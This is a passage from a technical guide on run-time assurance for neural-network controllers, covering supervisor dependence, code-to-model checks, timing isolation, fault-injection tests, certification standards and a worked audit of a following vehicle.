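A supervisor can also change the network it supervises. If the supervisor is active during training, the network may never learn to avoid danger, because the supervisor always steps in. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call this effect dependence. They trained 880 controllers, some with a supervisor and some without, to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds and tested every controller 100 times with the supervisor on and off.

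The table shows the success rates for one training algorithm and one type of supervisor. In some settings, the network received a penalty during training whenever the supervisor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with supervisor on | Success with supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
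| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, networks trained without the penalty failed about two-thirds of the time when the supervisor was off. The penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. Dependence was also partly due to chance, since networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds turned out differently. Across all the experiments, the networks that performed most consistently without a supervisor had trained without one and received a penalty for each safety violation. Where training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a supervisor with a penalty for interventions. Phan and colleagues use a similar penalty when they retrain a network in the Neural Simplex Architecture.

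A bound that holds for any learned controller still holds when the network depends on the supervisor. But dependence matters wherever the supervisor can miss something or react late, because the network will keep producing commands that need correcting. An auditor should therefore ask for simulated tests with the supervisor off, and for new tests after every retraining, because one good result may be due to a lucky seed.

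*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides more recent evidence from controllers that choose both a command and the time until the next update. Longer intervals save communication, but switching off the supervisor and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The cart and quadrotor also strayed two to three times as far from their target state. This comparison doesn't measure dependence as Hamilton and colleagues did, because it doesn't test the same trained network with the supervisor on and off. Another variant fixed the interval and let the network learn only the command. On the pendulum, the supervisor then overrode the network in 80.6% of steps, so the measured performance was mostly that of the fallback.

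## Testing the built system and deciding whether the evidence suffices

The proofs so far are about models. They apply to a real machine only if its code switches as the model does, its plant moves as the equations predict, and its computer runs every check on time whatever the network does. An auditor needs evidence that each condition holds, followed by tests of the complete machine.

### Matching the code to the model

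Engineers can generate the mode code from the model, or write it by hand and check it against the model. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a supervisor for a taxiing aircraft. The supervisor's developers generated two switching components from a formal specification, together with a proof of correctness. Generated code usually still depends on handwritten code that reads the sensors and converts units, so a correct state machine may receive a speed in the wrong unit.

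The comparison is quick for the following vehicle because the model has only 24 combinations of mode and inputs, so a test program can run all of them through the real code. The numeric guards need further tests just above and below each threshold and at the ends of each sensor's range. Suppose a programmer stores speed in centimetres per second and its square in a 16-bit variable, which can't hold a number above 65,535. At 20 m/s the square is 4,000,000, the variable wraps round to 2,304, and the code calculates a stopping distance of 2.3 centimetres instead of 40 metres. Neither the model checker nor the proof would reveal this error, because neither represents the variable's size.

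Structural coverage measures which parts of the code ran during testing. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers use it to look for unintended functions. They write tests from the requirements, and any code that never runs is either untested or not called for by any requirement, such as a leftover debugging switch that disables a guard. This works well for mode code but fails for networks because, as Cofer points out, a few tests can reach 100% coverage without revealing unintended behaviour. Full coverage of the mode code doesn't validate its thresholds either, so the flawed 30-metre guard would pass.

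The auditor should also record a checksum of the installed program and its stored constants, and compare it with the checksum of the tested version.

### A proof joined to a monitor

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) tested how well a proof fits real driving software. The study covers the part of Autoware that computes steering and acceleration to follow a planned path. This controller is conventional, but the method would also suit a learned one because it checks only the commands and the vehicle's state.

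The model, adapted from the ground-robot proof by Bohrer and colleagues, describes a target point at position (*x*, *y*) relative to the vehicle. With *v* for speed, *k* for the curvature of the vehicle's path and *a* for acceleration,

*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1), *y*′ = −*vkx*, *v*′ = *a*.

The controller may choose any curvature *k* and acceleration *a* that meet two conditions. The curvature must keep the target within a tolerance ε of the arc the vehicle is driving on. The acceleration must stay within set limits and leave enough distance to reach the target speed. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that a vehicle that starts correctly and always meets these conditions stays in a narrow band leading to the target, and has the right speed if it gets there. A second proof shows that some sequence of permitted commands would take it there.

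Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators. A script cut the recordings into overlapping windows, each following the vehicle towards one target, and checked the conditions at every step. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM (physics engine) |
|---|---|---|
| Start conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
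| All conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| A condition broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The first proof predicts these zeros for a vehicle that drives past its target, since the band leads through the target area. The zeros are good evidence that Ishii translated Autoware's data into the model correctly, but they don't show that a vehicle that meets the conditions always reaches its target. A vehicle could stop far from the target and still meet the conditions, and Ishii excluded windows that did not extend to the target.

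The other rows matter more to an auditor. The proof did not apply to about 16% of windows in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM. The AWSIM figure is more informative because the simple simulator uses the same kind of vehicle equations as the proof, so it can't reveal errors in them. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM also produced no log.

The proof assumes at most 0.03 seconds between control steps, the longest interval Ishii observed, but the software allows 0.06. The monitor doesn't check this interval. The configuration limits acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, yet the logs contain values up to 2.5. Ishii set the limit in the proof to 1.5 to cover most of the logged values. An auditor would want to know how commands exceed the configured limit.

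Ishii checked the logs afterwards, so the monitor could not have stopped a vehicle. The proof does not cover collisions. Ishii considers the monitor fast enough to run during driving but leaves using it to enforce safety to future work.

A monitor for the following vehicle should also check that the speed falls by at least 5 m/s every second once the brakes reach full force. If each speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s, the measured change between two readings may be off by 1 m/s. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the monitor therefore needs half a second of full braking to detect the shortfall. That may be too late for the current stop, but the monitor can still make the supervisor use a lower value of *b* for the rest of the journey.

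### Timing and isolation on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two machines in which a network and its supervisor share one chip. A hypervisor gives the network and the supervisor separate processor cores and memory. In the first machine, which balances a pole on a rotating arm, only the supervisor's partition can access the sensors and the motor. The network receives measurements and returns commands as messages.

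The slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.976 milliseconds from start to finish, just under the 4-millisecond control period. At one exchange per period, 10,000 exchanges take only 40 seconds, so a longer run could well include a late one. The supervisor checks whether the network's message is fresh and can switch to the fallback if it isn't, so a late message reduces performance but not safety. Safety depends on the supervisor meeting its own deadline. To show that it does, engineers need a worst-case execution time, an upper limit calculated from the program and the processor, because the slowest measured run may not be the slowest possible.

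The pendulum supervisor's code also differs from its analysis. The supervisor computes an index that is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the edge of the computed recoverable region. It switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the learned controller when the index falls below 0.1. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, but they left the prediction out because computing time was short and the computed region was much smaller than the true one. The omission caused no failure in their experiments, but an auditor should record that the guarantee does not cover the supervisor as built.

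The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor. As it approaches an obstacle, the supervisor limits its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person confirms that it may continue. The network can't command more than 1 m/s, so in a normal run the first two limits never take effect. Nesti and colleagues therefore had to create the dangerous situations themselves:

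- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of 3 m/s and sent the rover towards a wall. It stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The supervisor ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.
- They doubled the network's output to imitate an attack. The supervisor limited the speed several times, and the rover completed the course.

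They had made the side zones smaller than the front zone partly because the network could not exceed 1 m/s. Doubling the output removes that reason, and they reported the full-speed test only for the front zone.

The imitation attack also barely tested the isolation, because it changed only the network's commands. For a stronger test, code in the network's partition should try to overwrite the supervisor's memory, send messages to the motors, use all the memory bandwidth it can get, and crash. The auditor then verifies that the time between the supervisor's checks never changes.

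### A fault-injection plan

For every check, the log should contain the time, each reading with its own timestamp, the result of each guard, the mode before and after, the network's command and the command the actuators received. Without the last two entries, nobody can tell whether the fallback really had control. The following vehicle needs at least these tests:

| Test | What the tester does | Log of a correct supervisor | Log of a faulty supervisor |
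|---|---|---|---|
| Force every transition | Supplies readings that make each guard true, alone and together with others | The mode changes as the table requires | A guard stays true for several checks and the mode doesn't change |
| Replace the network | Uses a program that always commands full throttle | Braking starts at the threshold | In the mode "brake", the actuator commands still follow the network's |
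| Delay or drop the network's outputs | Holds commands back for 0.1, 0.5 and 5 seconds, then stops them | A timeout triggers braking | An old command repeats exactly, or the supervisor's own checks come late |
| Fail each sensor | Freezes the reading, disconnects the sensor, or makes the value jump | The supervisor rejects the reading and brakes | The gap stays at exactly 60.0 metres during an approach, or jumps to the radar's maximum and the network restarts |
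| Start at the boundary | Drives at a soft target from just outside the threshold, at several speeds | The remaining gap matches the calculation | The remaining gap is too small, or the mode alternates at every check |
| Replay logs | Runs recorded readings through the mode table | The modes agree at every check | The modes differ, which points to a hidden variable, an unlisted transition or a different software version |

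The third test would immediately show that the mode table has no rule for a missing network command. Without one, the regulator might hold the last speed until the gap became too small.

A tester can force most transitions safely by feeding false readings into the supervisor while the vehicle is stationary. Boundary tests, however, need real brakes on a real road. In a replay, only the first difference from the original run is reliable evidence, because after that point the recorded readings come from a vehicle that was in the other mode.

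Tests on the real processor can reveal faults that simulation misses. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of simple simulations of a network that points a small satellite. They also ran ten tests on the spacecraft's processor and eight that included its attitude-control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated, and showed that commands came too often for the spacecraft to settle between them. The team had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults.

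### Deliberately bad controllers in aircraft tests

In the taxiing demonstration, Collins Aerospace ran a network at 4 p.m. that had been trained only on morning images. In another test, it ran a network at noon that had been trained only on afternoon images. The supervisor could order the aircraft to slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

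Collins and Boeing later tested a supervisor around Boeing's collision-avoidance network, the one that Marabou had shown to misbehave at the minimum distance. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* that the network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, and that in the failures the other aircraft had started too close. They conclude that the network needs a safety layer. Boeing demonstrated the network in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State.

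Cofer's test cases for the supervised system include ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving weather cell and an intentionally defective network. The defective network matters most for an audit because a set of ordinary encounters may not include any failures. With a 2% failure rate, 50 ordinary encounters would include no failure about 36% of the time. The fallback may also be unable to help if an encounter starts too close. Cofer does not give the number of encounters or interventions, so the demonstration shows that engineers can run such a test but doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate a failure rate.

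A badly trained network produces plausible, persistent errors, such as a slow drift towards the runway edge. Testers can also script a controller to aim for the worst case. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) proposed a formation-flying test that would use both a network and a scripted controller. One candidate aircraft was the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Guardrails later supervised a human pilot.

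The X-62A has its own, older supervisor. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and date from the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a safety pilot. The Test Pilot School left the trips unchanged when it installed learned controllers in 2022. In the proposed formation test, they would have been a second layer, able to switch off both the network and its newer supervisor.

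Leaving the trips unchanged keeps earlier evidence about them useful. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. Testing the learned controller from the first flight would provide little evidence about the one used on the last, but evidence about the trips still applies if the changes did not affect them or the aircraft's response. The learned controllers have since taken on new tasks. In the 2026 HAVE HEAT tests, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

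### Why few interventions are weak evidence

Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the learned controller during the 2023 dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the controller, but the dogfights did not test the switch. The report covers only the pilots' switch and gives no count of automatic trips.

A switch provides evidence about itself only when it has to act. The formula for missing a rare mode also gives the largest failure probability *p* that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with *k* independent successes and no failure:

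*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

| Successful interventions, no failures | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The delivery robot's three interventions on the urban track belong in the second row, no matter how many kilometres it drives without another. Fault injection can produce hundreds of interventions in a few days, but 299 repetitions of the same approach at the same speed provide much less evidence than 299 varied ones.

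A low count can also come from a guard that is too permissive, or from a disconnected monitor that always reports "safe". To tell these apart from a good network, the auditor plots the distance between the measured state and the guard's threshold. This margin stays large if the network is good, but if the monitor is disconnected, the recorded readings cross the threshold without triggering a switch. The auditor can detect a guard that is too permissive only by recalculating the threshold.

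### What reviewers ask for

The standard closest to this kind of audit is ASTM F3269, for unmanned aircraft. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and a revision in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the draft revision in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the supervised function would otherwise need. At every operating point, the designer must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation there. The trusted parts may use unassured data only after checking it. The appendices of the 2021 edition include a machine-learning autopilot and a timing example.

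Under this rule, the following vehicle must not drive at 20 m/s on a wet road if its guard assumes dry-road braking. A guard suited to wet-road braking would make that speed acceptable again.

NASA has mainly contributed research. Its January 2023 roadmap sets out what engineers still need to learn about verifying autonomous systems, but it is not a certification standard. Ancel (2024) provides a useful example of practice, describing NASA drone flight tests in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot and could carry out an emergency response automatically or through the pilot.

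The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE address the network itself. EASA issued guidance for comment in February 2023 on machine learning that assists people or works together with them. The committee's document, AS6983, was still in preparation in May 2023. Under its outline, developers would define the operating conditions, show that the training data represents them, and verify three properties of the trained network: sensible behaviour between training examples, small changes in output for small changes in input, and robustness near the edge of the operating conditions. They would then repeat some of these checks on the target hardware.

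Both documents may have changed in the more than three years since those dates, so a reviewer in late 2026 should ask which edition the applicant used and whether the authority accepts it. Neither document replaces the evidence for the mode code. In 2023, Cofer expected that small networks with a few numerical inputs could meet such requirements, but that complex vision networks could not yet. A supervisor remains one of the available tools for complex vision networks.

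### A worked finding for the following vehicle

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies assurance arguments to the US military's airworthiness criteria for a network with a supervisor. These arguments link each safety claim to its evidence. An audit finding can take the same form, with a column for the assumption the evidence depends on.

Suppose the developers of the following vehicle have filled the gaps in their mode table. The supervisor powers up in "stopped", checks every 0.1 seconds, and rejects radar and speed readings more than 0.05 seconds old. Processing takes at most another 0.05 seconds. A limiter in ordinary code prevents speeds above 20 m/s, and the margin *m* is 12 metres. In 60 boundary tests at 20 m/s on a dry track, the vehicle always stopped in time. (All these figures are invented.)

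The auditor recalculates the distance the vehicle needs, cautiously assuming that the throttle stays fully open until the brakes respond:

| Part of the stop | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds of delay, accelerating from 20 to 20.6 m/s | 4.1 m |
| 0.4 seconds while the brakes build up to full force | 8.1 m |
| Full braking at 5 m/s² from 19.6 m/s | 38.4 m |
| Total | 50.6 m |

With perfect readings, the guard triggers at 40 + 12 = 52 metres, which leaves 1.4 metres to spare. But with the sensor errors assumed earlier (10 centimetres plus 5% for the gap, 0.5 m/s for the speed), the guard may not trigger until the true gap is 47.5 metres, and the vehicle would then hit a stationary vehicle at about 5.5 m/s. The 60 tests did not reveal this because the test vehicle's sensors happened to be accurate.

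| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor brakes whenever its guard holds | Model checking, the same 24 cases run on the installed code, replayed logs | The checksum still matches | Accepted |
| The network can't move the vehicle in "brake" or "stopped" | Wiring inspection, failed attempts to write to the actuators | The hypervisor's configuration is unchanged | Accepted |
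| The brakes respond within 0.2 seconds | Worst-case timing analysis, overload tests | The brake controller meets its specification | Accepted |
| Full braking delivers 5 m/s² | 60 measured stops | Dry road, tested tyres and load | Accepted for dry roads, but nothing prevents driving in rain |
| The vehicle stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle | Stopping calculation, 60 boundary tests | Perfect gap and speed readings | Rejected |
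| The radar detects every vehicle ahead | Data sheet, test drives | No fault misleads the network and the guard together | Open, because both use the same radar |

To correct the rejected claim, the developers need a margin of at least 15.2 metres at 20 m/s. They also need a guard for wet roads, and either a second way to measure the gap or evidence that a radar fault is harmless. Until then, the auditor should not approve driving under the network's control.

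The model-checking result still holds because it doesn't depend on *m*. The developers have to repeat the numeric code tests, the stopping calculation and the boundary tests with the largest permitted sensor errors added to the readings. After retraining the network, they can keep all the accepted evidence, provided the new version runs in the same partition with the same access.
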